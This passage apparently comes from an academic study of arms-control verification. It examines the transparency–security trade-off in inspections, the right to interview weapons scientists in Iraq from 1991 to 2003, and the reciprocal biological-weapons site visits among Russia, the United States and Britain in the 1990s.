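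Both analyses compare who inspects, what prompts an inspection and how much of a site is open, but neither has a variable for interviews. The published figures therefore cannot show whether peers grant the right to question individuals less often than coerced states do. A sample that begins in 1959 also leaves out the treaties and occupation laws imposed on Germany and Japan. To make that comparison, someone would have to go back to the treaty texts and code each of the five questions about interviews.

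### How inspection can reveal too much

If the United States could have questioned every engineer at Votkinsk, it would have learned whether the plant was still making SS-20s, but also a lot about the SS-25, which the Soviet Union was entitled to keep and might one day have to use. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a dangerous military advantage.

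Their model has two states. State A monitors, and state B might arm. Each year they divide something worth 1, and each values a payoff next year at nine-tenths of the same payoff now, so the whole stream is worth 10. (The nine-tenths and the other figures here are invented, but they satisfy the model's conditions.)

Without a deal, B can try to arm. An attempt lowers B's payoff by 0.3 and has a one-in-five chance of success by the following year. In a conflict, which can mean a war or an arms race, each side ends up with 4.5 and they waste the remaining 1. If B arms successfully, its position becomes worth 8.5. The expected gain from an attempt is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 × (8.5 − 4.5) = 0.72, well above the 0.3 B gives up.

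A can foresee this. If A let B keep trying, B would spend about 1.07 on average before it succeeded. That would leave less than 9 to divide, which is not enough to give each side the 4.5 it can get from conflict. So they fight or race, although both would have preferred an agreement.

A deal saves the 1 that conflict would have wasted, and A can use that saving to reward B for not arming. B loses the reward if its attempt to arm succeeds, since everyone will then know, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. If *t* is the chance that A detects a failed attempt, B's expected loss of rewards from cheating is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*) × 1, and its gain is 0.72 − 0.3 = 0.42. The deal holds only if the loss is at least as large as the gain, so *t* must be at least one-third. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

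If state A's satellites cannot verify that state B is complying with an arms deal, B can admit inspectors. But the inspectors may learn things that would help A in a conflict, such as where B's defences are weak. A will then keep to the deal only if the deal is worth at least as much to A as exploiting that knowledge.

B also has an alternative, which is to expel the inspectors and arm openly. This is worth 0.2 × 8.5 + 0.8 × 4.5 − 0.3/0.9, or about 4.97. The two sides have only 10 to share, so the deal collapses if A's value from conflict rises above about 5.03, a limit called the security requirement.

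| What A can use | Chance of detecting a failed attempt | Chance needed | A's value from conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 0.20 | 0.33 | 4.50 | No deal: B would cheat |
| Satellites and monitors at factory gates | 0.50 | 0.38 | 4.70 | Deal |
| Satellites, monitors and private interviews with any engineer | 0.90 | 0.53 | 5.30 | No deal: A would exploit what it learned |

The table assumes that whatever A gains in a conflict, B loses. The chance needed rises because a stronger A claims more of the deal and leaves less to reward B.

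Interviews fail in this example even though they are by far the best way to detect cheating, but that result depends on the numbers chosen. Coe and Vaynman's model treats monitoring as a single quantity and does not distinguish people from buildings, so it cannot show that interviews reveal more unrelated secrets than a factory tour does. It does show why it matters whether they do. The argument for managed access is that the deal would hold again if limits on the questions reduced A's value from conflict to 4.90 and still left a 0.70 chance of detection.

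In the model's online appendix, Coe and Vaynman note that without a deal, B keeps inspectors out even though A already knows that B will try to arm. B does this to protect its position in a conflict. A state that refuses interviews may similarly have secrets worth protecting without violating anything. The appendix also extends the model to two states that can both arm and both inspect, which is closer to the American-Soviet case, with similar results.

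If the trade-off explains the escort rules, peers should accept questions about the weapon being limited and refuse those that lead to other subjects. They should allow broader questioning when they have few other secrets related to that weapon, or when they trust a third party to ask the questions and report only whether the state is complying. Coerced states would dislike open-ended interviews for the same reasons, but would find them harder to refuse.

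The INF Treaty negotiations are good evidence that reciprocity limited what each side would allow. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at missile-related sites, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to American stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Superior Soviet power hardly explains why the United States dropped a demand that it was unwilling to meet itself. Reciprocity also helps to explain the rule in START, which protected American engineers from questions as much as Soviet ones.

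The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced the narrower inspections and the sensor at the factory gate. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders had also changed their minds, deciding that their military opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence and that the risk to Soviet power was small. This evidence is less reliable, because officials who have decided to sign a treaty have every reason to play down the risks, and those who dislike one can always cite secrecy.

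An older case does not have this weakness, because the evidence comes from what the British wrote to each other in private. In the early 1930s France wanted any agreement on land and air forces to include inspections. The Admiralty objected that inspectors would discover how low some British stocks of war material were. Britain had guaranteed France's security under the Locarno treaties, and ministers feared that France would stop believing in the guarantee if it learned about the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had nothing illegal to hide, but a few frank conversations with supply officers would have done the same damage as a tour of the depots.

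### When counting is enough

A more mundane explanation for the escort rules is that missile inspectors had little use for interviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes how treaties since the 1980s have had the two sides exchange data and then confirm it through on-site inspections. If a declaration lists twelve missiles at a base, inspectors can count them, and interviewing personnel there would add very little.

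If this explanation is right, negotiators will not ask for interviews when the weapon is large and easy to recognise, but will ask when it is small, quick to hide or hard to tell from civilian equipment. Capital ships between the world wars are an extreme example of an easily recognised weapon. Coe and Vaynman report that the great powers limited them by treaty without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could hardly miss a battleship under construction.

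Aircraft were much harder to monitor, partly because of the people who worked on them. British officials noted in 1921 that France could use conscription to draft highly skilled mechanics into its air force "from all trades". In peacetime those mechanics would be working in civilian garages and factories, so inspectors could not have found them by counting the air force's own staff or visiting aerodromes.

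Most technologies are more like aircraft, which also have civilian uses, than like battleships. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) observes that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree, so states want to restrain the military competition without giving up the civilian benefits. When the same machine serves both purposes, inspectors learn little by finding it. They need to know what its operators are doing with it, and the obvious way to find out is to ask them.

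Coe and Vaynman argue that a capability that is small or closely resembles civilian equipment requires more intrusive monitoring, which exposes more secrets. Inspectors are therefore likely to want interviews most in the cases where peer states have most reason to refuse them. The missile treaties don't show whether peer states would accept interviews in such cases, because inspectors could do their work at the gate.

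The best-known interviews may also come from an unrepresentative set of cases. Inspectors checking a declared stockpile look at what is there, but those who have discovered a hidden programme have to reconstruct what happened, often after the state has destroyed documents and equipment, so they need the people who did the work. The Iraqi who explained the puzzling centrifuge design in five minutes was useful for this reason. In Iraq, inspectors got the access to discover the programme because the country had lost a war. Defeat and interviews would therefore appear together in the record even if the discovery, more than the defeat, had created the demand for interviews.

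The selection explanation predicts that a defeated state with no suspected programme will face few questions, and that a peer state will face demands for interviews if others come to believe it has been hiding a weapons programme. Occupied Japan roughly fits the first prediction, because the occupiers could have interviewed anyone but soon relaxed their checks on laboratories. The bargaining-power and trade-off explanations both predict that a peer state would resist such demands.

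The visits that Russia, the United States and Britain arranged to one another's biological facilities in the 1990s are therefore a better test, because they involved peers, a suspected hidden programme and a technology that inspectors cannot verify just by counting.

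## Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq had both lost a war and hidden weapons programmes, so its case alone cannot show whether inspectors question scientists because a state was defeated or because its hidden programmes were discovered. But the Security Council rewrote the inspectors' rights several times between 1991 and 2002, and Iraq's openness sometimes changed when those rights had not. What the inspectors could demand can therefore be compared with what they got.

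### The first interview right, 1991

Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, did not mention interviews. Iraq had 15 days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its banned weapons and had to let inspectors check the declaration on site, but it did not have to name anyone who had worked on the weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled nuclear inspections, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Like the Treaty of Versailles, the resolution imposed duties on a government that had lost a war and stayed in office.

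The inspectors' right to interview people came a month later, in an exchange of letters between the United Nations and Iraq. One of the twelve rights listed there allowed UNSCOM to copy records, photograph or remove objects "and to conduct interviews". The letters did not specify whom the inspectors could question, where, or who else could be in the room. They required only the names of the UN's own people and of the official representing Iraq at each inspection. Iraq's foreign minister accepted the terms on 17 May. According to the chronology in the United Nations' *UNSCOM*, they had taken effect three days earlier, on the first inspectors' arrival.

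Iraq soon gave the Council reasons to ask for more. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from lorries carrying uranium-enrichment equipment, and in July the IAEA's board found that Iraq had broken its promise to declare its nuclear material. The United Nations' *Note du Secrétaire général* (1991), which contains the IAEA's monitoring plan, lists the demands the Council then made in Resolution 707. Iraq had to give a full account of its programmes, stop moving and hiding equipment, and answer all of the inspectors' questions promptly and completely. The letters of May had not required Iraq to answer questions. The new duty applied to the state rather than to individual Iraqis, so the government could still decide who spoke.

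In September 1991, Iraqi forces held a team of inspectors in a car park for four days in a dispute over documents the team had found. The following month the UN Security Council passed Resolution 715, which approved long-term monitoring plans for the IAEA and UNSCOM. Under the IAEA's plan, Iraq had to provide inventories of its nuclear material, equipment and isotopes, its nuclear plans for the next five years, and a list of every site with a power supply above 10 megawatts. The plan did not require a similar inventory of staff, although the agency could request any other information it needed.

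The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand and Twelfth Meeting* (1991) covers the meeting that adopted the plans. Iraq's ambassador, Abdul Amir al-Anbari, called the arrangement "a new type of occupation". He asked whether any other international body could demand an answer to every question, even an arbitrary, irrelevant or unanswerable one. Sir David Hannay, for Britain, replied that the rules were strict because Iraq had a long record of evasion. It had, for instance, called its nuclear weapons programme "Petrochemicals Project Number 3". Hannay was right about Iraq's record, but any government with secrets, even an honest one, could make al-Anbari's complaint.

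### Spokesmen, minders and a defector

Iraq evaded its duty to answer inspectors' questions about laser enrichment by denying that it had a programme, which let it claim that it had no staff to list or bring to an interview. In October 1991 IAEA inspectors asked whether Iraq had tried to enrich uranium with lasers. The IAEA later reported that a senior official denied this in writing and stated that Iraq consequently had no personnel who had done such work. In May 1994 other governments gave the agency information that Iraq had invested heavily in laser enrichment.

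Inspectors could talk to people about the centrifuge programme, but one veteran in the PNNL discussion says that until August 1995 they were essentially dealing with spokesmen. Officials had briefed these men, who did not really understand the work, and their answers created contradictions that both sides then had to spend time resolving. Another veteran remembers a decent man who began to sweat whenever he started reciting the official line. The inspectors used to tease him into putting his notes away.

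When Iraq did produce the people inspectors wanted to interview, they rarely came alone. Squassoni (2003), in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, lists the presence of Iraqi "minders" at interviews among the major problems of the 1990s. Iraq also bugged the inspectors' hotels and offices. In 1993, while investigating an alleged chemical attack on opposition forces, UNSCOM asked to interview soldiers who had been near the site at the time, but Iraq refused, according to the United Nations.

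In August 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected and gave foreign governments a great deal of information about the weapons programmes. Iraq then acknowledged that Al Atheer, which inspectors had destroyed in 1992, had been a nuclear weapons laboratory. It also let the IAEA talk to anyone who had worked on a given report.

Besides exposing lies, these interviews helped inspectors understand the programme. The veterans in the PNNL discussion recall that some Iraqi reports had exaggerated the programme's progress, and that its scientists could explain what had gone wrong. The inspectors had also refused to believe that two teams whose work should have been connected had never cooperated. They kept asking until they put both teams at one table and saw how much they hated each other, which made the lack of cooperation seem quite believable.

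Inspectors had held the interview right since May 1991, and the Council did not strengthen it in 1995. Iraq became more forthcoming that year when Kamel's defection made its old account useless. This suggests that access to people depends heavily on whether a state still has something to gain by hiding them. Coercion also mattered. A state on equal terms with the inspecting powers could have responded to an embarrassing defection by refusing all inspectors, but Iraq already had them in the country and needed their approval to have sanctions lifted.

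UNSCOM relied on interviews to the end. In a January 1999 report, the United Nations commission listed them among the five main forms its work had taken. The Security Council had strengthened the right to interview in June 1997, after Iraq kept inspectors out of several sites. In Resolution 1115, it demanded access to "officials and other persons under the authority of the Iraqi Government" whom UNSCOM wished to interview (United Nations, 1997). That wording would have covered the soldiers whom Iraq had withheld in 1993. The Council also asked UNSCOM's chairman to assess Iraq's compliance, and the United Nations published one such assessment in 1998 as an annex to a report.

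In October 1997 the UN Security Council repeated the demand in Resolution 1134, but China, France and Russia abstained. Six days later Iraq announced new conditions for UNSCOM's work and demanded that its American staff leave. At the Council's November meeting, Sir John Weston, the British ambassador, recalled its earlier warning that it would act against individual officials who obstructed inspections. The Council then restricted those officials' foreign travel. Such a penalty targets obstruction more narrowly than one on the whole country, and it need not fall on a scientist who refuses to talk for his own reasons.

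The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. In 1999 a United Nations panel reviewed the options for resuming monitoring, and that December the Security Council passed Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The resolution kept the 1997 wording on interviews almost unchanged and did not require a list of names.

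The main reform was to require UNMOVIC's inspectors to be UN employees. UNSCOM had drawn on experts from member governments, and Iraq complained that they were collecting intelligence, in some cases to help select targets for air strikes. Squassoni notes that some of these claims proved correct. A scientist deciding how much to say would care whether inspectors worked for the UN or for a government, but the change had no immediate effect because Iraq did not let UNMOVIC in for three years.

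### Resolution 1441 and the draft before it

By the autumn of 2002, Iraq had been without inspectors for almost four years, and the US Congress had authorised President George W. Bush to use force. On 8 November, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, whose full text is in the UN's *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002).

Paragraph 5 of UN Security Council Resolution 1441 (2002) required Iraq to provide "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access to all officials and other persons" whom the inspectors wanted to interview. The inspectors could choose how and where to hold interviews, inside Iraq or abroad, and could help interviewees and their family members travel abroad. They alone decided whether an Iraqi official could attend. Paragraph 7 entitled them to "the names of all personnel currently and formerly associated"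 with Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes and the facilities that supported them.

The demand for names was new, and the right to interview was wider than in 1997. It no longer covered only people under the Iraqi government's authority, so it included retired engineers and private businessmen. If Ilse Varga, the engineer in the hypothetical case, had worked on one of these programmes, the inspectors could have demanded her name, questioned her alone about the missing seven months, and offered to fly her and her family abroad for the interview.

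Resolution 1441 also bound Iraq to inspection terms it had not confirmed. On 8 October Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, and Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, had written to General Amir al-Saadi, an adviser to Saddam Hussein, listing what they thought Iraq had accepted in talks in Vienna. The list included interviews with anyone in Iraq who might have relevant information, in a manner and place of the inspectors' choosing. Iraq had still not confirmed the arrangements a month later, so the Council attached the letter to the resolution. Iraqi escorts had to help the inspectors communicate with the people they wanted to interview, which was almost the opposite of the escort's role under START.

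In October, the United States and Britain had circulated a draft that they never formally submitted. The Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq published the text, which differs from the final resolution in several ways that would have mattered to Iraqi scientists.

| Matter | American-British draft | Resolution 1441 |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi officials at interviews | Always excluded | Inspectors decide |
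| Names Iraq must supply | Everyone associated with the programmes | Everyone "currently and formerly" associated with them |
| Who may suggest interviewees | Any permanent member of the Council, which then receives a report on the results | Any UN member; the inspectors report the results to the Council |
| Who joins the inspection team | Inspectors choose, but any permanent member may ask for a place | Inspectors choose |
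| If Iraq fails to cooperate | A material breach, which authorises member states to use force | A material breach, which the Council meets to consider |

The draft would have let the United States propose an engineer for questioning, ask for a place on the team that questioned him without any Iraqi witness, and receive a report on the results. That comes close to an interrogation by a foreign intelligence service. If Iraq had failed to produce the engineer, Washington could have treated that as permission to go to war.

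The final text let the inspectors admit a witness if a scientist wanted one. But it was stricter than the draft in one respect, because the word "formerly" brought in people who had left the programmes. Much of the work the inspectors were asking about dated from before 1991, so many of the best sources probably had other jobs by then.

Kerr (2002), in *UN Weapons Inspections Begin in Iraq*, attributes the final wording to weeks of bargaining among Council members, several of whom feared that the earlier wording would automatically trigger an attack. Iraq was not on the Council, so any protection its scientists gained from the changes came from other governments, whose main concern was preventing an automatic war.

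### Why Iraq's acceptance was not agreement between equals

The Security Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to order sanctions or authorise force once it has found a threat to international peace. All UN members must carry out its decisions, and an order binds the state it targets whether or not that state agrees.

Iraq formally accepted both Resolution 687 and Resolution 1441. When it accepted the first, in April 1991, its army had just lost a war, it was under a trade embargo, and the ceasefire depended on its acceptance. Al-Anbari told the Council that October that his government regretted having accepted without a guarantee that the embargo would end. In November 2002 Iraq's parliament voted to reject Resolution 1441, and the next day the foreign minister accepted it in a letter of protest. In a second letter, Iraq complained that the resolution gave Washington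 cover for using force. Iraq had seven days to confirm that it would comply, but the resolution was binding either way, so its answer could affect how soon a war began but not what the inspectors were entitled to demand.

The Council could not have done the same to the United States or China, because each of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto a Chapter VII decision. In 1991, al-Anbari warned the countries supporting the monitoring plans that they might be next. This was no threat to the permanent members, but inspectors did later seek access to scientists in Iran, North Korea and Syria, none of which has a veto.

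All five permanent members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 715 in 1991 and Resolution 1441 in 2002. None had itself accepted private interviews, interviews abroad or a list of its former weapons staff. The contrast was sharpest in the summer of 1991, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, with its escort rule, on 31 July and then voted on 15 August for Resolution 707, which obliged Iraq to answer every question the inspectors asked.

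The comparison is imperfect, because inspectors had caught Iraq hiding a nuclear programme, while START mostly covered missiles, which inspectors could count. But these technical reasons cannot easily explain the whole difference. Neither superpower thought questioning scientists was useless, and each was willing to demand answers from a state that could not demand any in return.

China's record is more mixed than its votes on these three resolutions suggest. It abstained on Resolutions 1134 and 1284, as did France and Russia. After the vote on Resolution 1441, its ambassador, Zhang Yishan, welcomed the removal of any automatic use of force and urged the inspectors to learn from UNSCOM's experience. According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, none of the fifteen members objected to the private interviews or the list of names. An American negotiator could cite China's vote as evidence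 that it considers such powers legitimate in some circumstances, but China could readily reply that those circumstances were a lost war and an order under Chapter VII.

### How the inspectors used their powers

The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* rightly describes the inspectors' mandate as stronger than any they had held before. They began inspecting on 27 November 2002 and had about 16 weeks to use that mandate.

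IAEA inspectors at first questioned scientists during site visits, as they had in the past. In December the agency began private interviews, drawing on a list of hundreds of Iraqis connected with the old nuclear programme, according to Gulf News. A spokesman would not say how many people it had met.

By the end of December Iraq had given the inspectors a list of 500 experts. According to Squassoni, the pre-1991 nuclear programme alone employed thousands of scientists, so the list could not have included everyone who had worked on all four kinds of weapon. Blix told the Council in January that Iraq needed to cooperate better in providing names and making interviews credible. The Council never ruled on whether the shortfall was a further breach. Even the most demanding personnel declaration in any of these cases therefore depended on the inspected government's willingness to fill it in. The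 inspectors could spot the gaps mainly because they had spent the 1990s learning about the programmes.

Inspectors held few private interviews. UNMOVIC asked to see 38 people and interviewed five privately in February 2003 and nine in March. The IAEA held more than nine private interviews in February, mostly with scientists from the centrifuge programme. Together, they held at least 24 in the two months, in an operation that carried out about 750 inspections. Iraq had reportedly discouraged scientists from meeting inspectors alone, but it relented by mid-February under the threat of war.

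Some of the interviews were tape-recorded. Officials can later check a recording, so a scientist may speak as carefully as if one of them were listening. Other interviews seem to have met the resolution's standard. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* reports that on one day UNMOVIC questioned a senior scientist for about four hours and a missile expert for two and a half, and the IAEA interviewed a chemical engineer for two and a half hours, all without an Iraqi witness present.

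Inspectors' access to scientists in Iraq fell well short of their rights on paper, but it still went well beyond what the superpowers allowed each other. An American monitor at Votkinsk had no right to spend four hours alone with a missile expert. The difference was much smaller before August 1995, when the IAEA mostly met spokesmen, much as missile inspectors under START put their questions to an escort. Those years provide the best evidence for the argument that defeat explains very little.

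The inspectors held no interviews abroad, although Iraq had agreed by the end of December to let scientists leave for them if they wished. The Bush administration pressed hard for such interviews, arguing that scientists could speak freely only outside the country. Blix was reluctant and suggested that it was not the UN's job to entice defectors or abduct people. ElBaradei told reporters that he would hold the interviews if Washington assured him that the scientists could get asylum or return safely. Washington could grant asylum but could hardly guarantee how Baghdad would treat scientists who returned.

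IAEA staff also had doubts about interviewing scientists abroad. One veteran recalls that the agency was under considerable pressure to support the idea while the Security Council was negotiating the resolution. Another objected that scientists would still not speak freely if their relatives stayed behind. The resolution partly answered this objection by allowing family members to travel, but a government can also threaten a scientist's parents, cousins or colleagues, and the UN could not move them all.

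By 7 March Blix had come to think that interviews abroad might show that scientists were free of undue pressure, and he planned to request some soon. The idea was never tested, because the inspectors withdrew on 18 March and the invasion began the next day.

Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, thought the inspectors had been too cautious. He wanted the UN to offer a safe haven to anyone who needed one in order to tell the truth, and estimated that with 100 green cards (US permanent residence permits) UNSCOM could quickly have accounted for the weapons programmes. This is plausible for the early 1990s, when hundreds of people knew about things Iraq was still hiding. He also compared the inspections with those in Germany between the world wars and concluded that disarming a country by coercion through an international organisation was doomed to fail.

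The outcome suggests that Duelfer was too pessimistic. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion and that he later headed, found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq had largely disarmed, but the inspectors had been unable to prove it. Interviews were a poor remedy because a scientist's truthful denial that any weapons remained sounded just like a rehearsed one.

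### The scientist's liberty and safety

Even if interviews abroad had worked, inspectors would have needed to consider how the interviews affected the scientists. Resolution 1441 gave inspectors rights and Iraq duties, but it gave scientists no right to refuse an interview, bring a lawyer or colleague, or learn who would receive their answers. Scientists could ask for a witness, but the inspectors had "sole discretion" over whether Iraqi observers attended.

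An Iraqi scientist might have had good reasons to ask for his interview with inspectors to be taped. After a private interview, his superiors could suspect that he had given something away, and he could not prove otherwise. The danger was serious, since Saddam Hussein's regime had lured Hussein Kamel back to Iraq and killed him. A recorder that looked like obstruction could also have protected the scientist. Inspectors face a dilemma because it is hard to tell from outside whether a scientist or his government wanted the recorder, and privacy may make the scientist more candid but also put him in greater danger.

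A list of names can endanger people whom inspectors never meet. Iraq had good reason to fear that information given to inspectors would reach foreign intelligence services, which could have used a list of its missile engineers to recruit or target them. According to Kerr, Blix himself said that UNSCOM had lost its legitimacy by getting too close to intelligence agencies. Making the inspectors UN employees reduced this risk but could not remove it.

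Under Iraq's interpretation, scientists could choose whether to go abroad, but their options were poor. The resolution did not promise them asylum, a home or an income in another country, and the UN had no experience of resettling defectors. A bill in the US Congress, the Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003, would have offered visas to scientists from the weapons programmes, but their safety would then have depended on the US government, which wanted their information and was preparing to invade their country.

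Rewards can also distort testimony. If a visa depends on having something valuable to report, a scientist with nothing to reveal has a reason to invent something. Squassoni found that, after March 2003, critics increasingly questioned the accuracy of what defectors had told Washington about Iraq's weapons. Offering asylum regardless of the answers would avoid much of this problem, but it would cost more and many people would presumably apply.

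Iraqi scientists were compelled to give interviews without the protections that most democracies give witnesses who are forced to testify in court. Courts in those countries let witnesses consult a lawyer, limit what they must reveal about their own crimes, and punish anyone who threatens them. Supporters of compulsory interviews can cite court testimony as a precedent, but these protections make the comparison an argument for the objection. In occupied Germany, Law No. 25 at least provided that past weapons work was not in itself a ground for punishment. In the Western European Union, an arms company that thought inspectors had abused their powers could have gone to a tribunal.

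The IAEA's interviewers tried to make up for this through their own conduct. One veteran in the PNNL discussion, who conducted dozens of interviews, made it a rule never to tell anyone "you're lying". He thought of the interviewees as on duty, often with officials beside them to make sure they kept to the official line. He also thought access to individuals was legally hard to enforce, partly because of human rights, even with the powers Resolution 687 gave inspectors.

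After the invasion, General al-Saadi, to whom Blix and ElBaradei had addressed their letter about interviews, surrendered to American forces in April 2003, still insisting that Iraq had no banned weapons. The Americans detained him and, as in Germany in 1945, no longer needed a resolution to question him.

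## Reciprocal visits by Russia, the United States and Britain, 1991 to 2001

In January 1991, three months before the Security Council set the ceasefire terms for Iraq, American and British officials visited four Soviet research institutes to ask about biological weapons. The Soviet Union had not been defeated, and it had a veto in the Council. That December a Soviet team toured four sites in the United States, and in 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed in writing that such visits would include interviews with staff. This episode is the strongest evidence against the claim that states refuse their peers this kind of access.

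### A defector's evidence

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Western governments had worried about Soviet compliance since 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a weapons factory at Sverdlovsk. By the mid-1980s they had plenty of intelligence, but their leaders paid attention only when a witness came forward. In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director at an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He had worked for Biopreparat, an organisation the Soviet government had set up in 1973 as civilian cover for weapons work.

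David Kelly's chapter in VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002* is the fullest account of what followed. Kelly, a British government microbiologist and inspector, was the only person who took part in all the visits. He had a case to make against Russia, and outsiders can check only parts of his account because the governments kept the official visit reports secret.

President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, with Pasechnik's information. In 1990 Gorbachev invited American and British officials to visit Biopreparat. The two sides then negotiated at length over which sites the visitors would see, how many could come, how long they could stay, what they could record and even which vaccinations they needed. Meanwhile the institutes cleaned up and prepared cover stories.

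At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the hosts kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories by citing quarantine rules. In Leningrad, they said some milling machines were for grinding salt. The most serious incident happened at Koltsovo, in Siberia, where technical staff admitted that the institute was researching smallpox and senior officials then contradicted them. The staff's admission is the kind of accidental disclosure that Baker and colleagues have in mind.

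Kelly was still unhappy with the visits. Discussions were stilted, the visitors could do nothing with documents, and the two sides argued about taking samples.

By late 1990 Soviet negotiators had made clear they expected visits in return. In December 1991 their team went to Dugway in Utah, Fort Detrick in Maryland, Pine Bluff in Arkansas and a contractor in Pennsylvania that supplied vaccines to the American military. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, and the visitors found decaying bunkers and derelict weapons-filling lines. They nevertheless claimed that the Americans had a mothballed capability. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat and a member of the Soviet team, later defected to the United States and confirmed that the Soviet side had used deception before and during the visits.

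### What the three governments promised in 1992

New information from defectors led the British and American governments to protest again in August 1992, this time to Boris Yeltsin's Russia. Officials met in Moscow in September and issued a joint statement, reproduced in the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). Russia agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with "unrestricted access, sampling, interviews with personnel, and audio and video taping". After the first visits to Russia, visits to American and British facilities would follow "on the same basis". For military sites, the three governments agreed only to set up a working group to consider reciprocal visits with equally broad access.

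The Trilateral Agreement, as the statement became known, had no equivalent of START's escort rule. It was a political commitment, not a treaty, but it explicitly gave each side's visitors the right to conduct interviews. The strong claim that peers never grant each other this right is therefore hard to defend.

The weaker form is easier to defend, because the statement left most of the five questions about interviews open. It gave the purpose as removing ambiguities about compliance, and it protected proprietary information. It did not settle who would choose the interviewees, whether officials could sit in, or what would follow a refusal. A senior American official read it broadly, telling reporters that the visitors had a right to interview "the workers and scientists" (Dybvik, 1992, *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program*). Russia might have read the same words as a promise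 to provide someone suitable to interview.

The order of the visits was also unequal. The same official said that American willingness to receive Russians at civilian research facilities depended on "a positive outcome" of the first visits to Russia. On that reading, Russia had to earn reciprocal visits through good behaviour, and the United States would decide whether it had.

### Whether Russia was a peer

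Russia meets the definition of a peer, and Kelly expected it to veto any Security Council inquiry into its biological programme. It is less clear whether the United States and Britain controlled something that Russia would have lost by refusing the visits. Russia needed Western help, and American law made aid for dismantling Soviet weapons conditional on a commitment to comply with arms-control agreements. The senior official Dybvik quoted thought the Russians understood that their conduct would affect START and the new chemical weapons treaty.

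This pressure was real, but Russia's later conduct suggests that it was fairly weak. Russia kept refusing to open its military biological sites and also got its officials into a private American drug company, neither of which Iraq could have done.

American consent is better evidence than Russian consent that states can accept such access voluntarily, because Russia's poverty may have influenced its decision. Nobody could have forced the United States to give foreign officials the right to interview its scientists, but it did so in exchange for the same right in Russia. Britain also consented, so there is evidence of voluntary acceptance even if Russia's consent is discounted entirely.

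### From unrestricted access to two-day visits

The first opportunity to question people under the new arrangement came in November 1992. Yeltsin had ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute and invited American and British observers. For four days the observers asked the questions while the senior Russian academics who were supposed to be investigating mostly watched. The commission concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper at the time. The observers thought the inquiry superficial and were frustrated by the work still going on at the institute.

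In May 1993 the three governments agreed on detailed rules that required the host to arrange a briefing on the site's current work and make sure that staff were "present and authorised to discuss past activity". The missile treaties had no equivalent of the second requirement. Under such a rule, the inspectors at Norhaven could have expected to meet someone allowed to talk about earlier years, possibly including the missing seven months. The scientists also needed the authorisation for their own safety, because without it they could have been imprisoned for discussing secret weapons work with foreigners.

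But a government that authorises people to speak can also choose who speaks and how much they say. Iraq also authorised its spokesmen before 1995. The May 1993 rules also limited recording and sampling and introduced managed access, eight months after the promise of unrestricted access.

American and British teams visited Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. The rules gave the hosts 24 hours' notice, though travel problems sometimes made it longer. At the first three sites the visitors found signs of large-scale production in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers and space for weapons-filling lines. All of this evidence came from buildings and equipment. Kelly reports no comparable discovery from an interview in these two years and mentions no private interview at any site.

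The visitors also argued with their hosts about where a site ended. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the visitors, but the parties settled on legal boundaries, which excluded those organisations. Russia would open them only if the visitors gave up another site, because the agreement allowed just four visits in a round. A rule that limits interviews to a site's personnel has the same weakness, because inspectors could not interview a scientist who had been moved to the organisation next door.

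In April 1994 officials met in London to discuss "Rules of the Road" for future visits. The rules limited visits to two days, defined sites narrowly and required all sides to agree on a visit's objectives in advance. Kelly thought the restrictions limited contact between visitors and staff. Earlier visits seem to have been longer. According to a 1999 parliamentary answer in Hansard, the Russian visit to Britain in March 1994 ran from the 22nd to the 25th, although those dates may include travel. The same answer describes the new rules as a document for visits to military biological facilities, but Russia never allowed a visit to one of its own.

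Kelly regarded Biopreparat as a respectable front on the edge of the Soviet programme that passed technology to the military. The visitors could therefore interview its staff but not the military scientists at the centre of the programme. At the London talks, the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes. Russia gave its account in Moscow that October, but it fell far short of what the Americans and British had expected.

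### Pfizer and Evans Medical

Russia chose two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer for its return visits, one at Groton in Connecticut and the other at Vigo in Indiana. Vigo had been an American plant for growing anthrax and filling weapons at the end of the Second World War. Pfizer feared for its commercial secrets and would not let the visitors in until Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The Russians came in February 1994, on 48 hours' notice, and found that the weapons equipment at Vigo dated from the 1940s.

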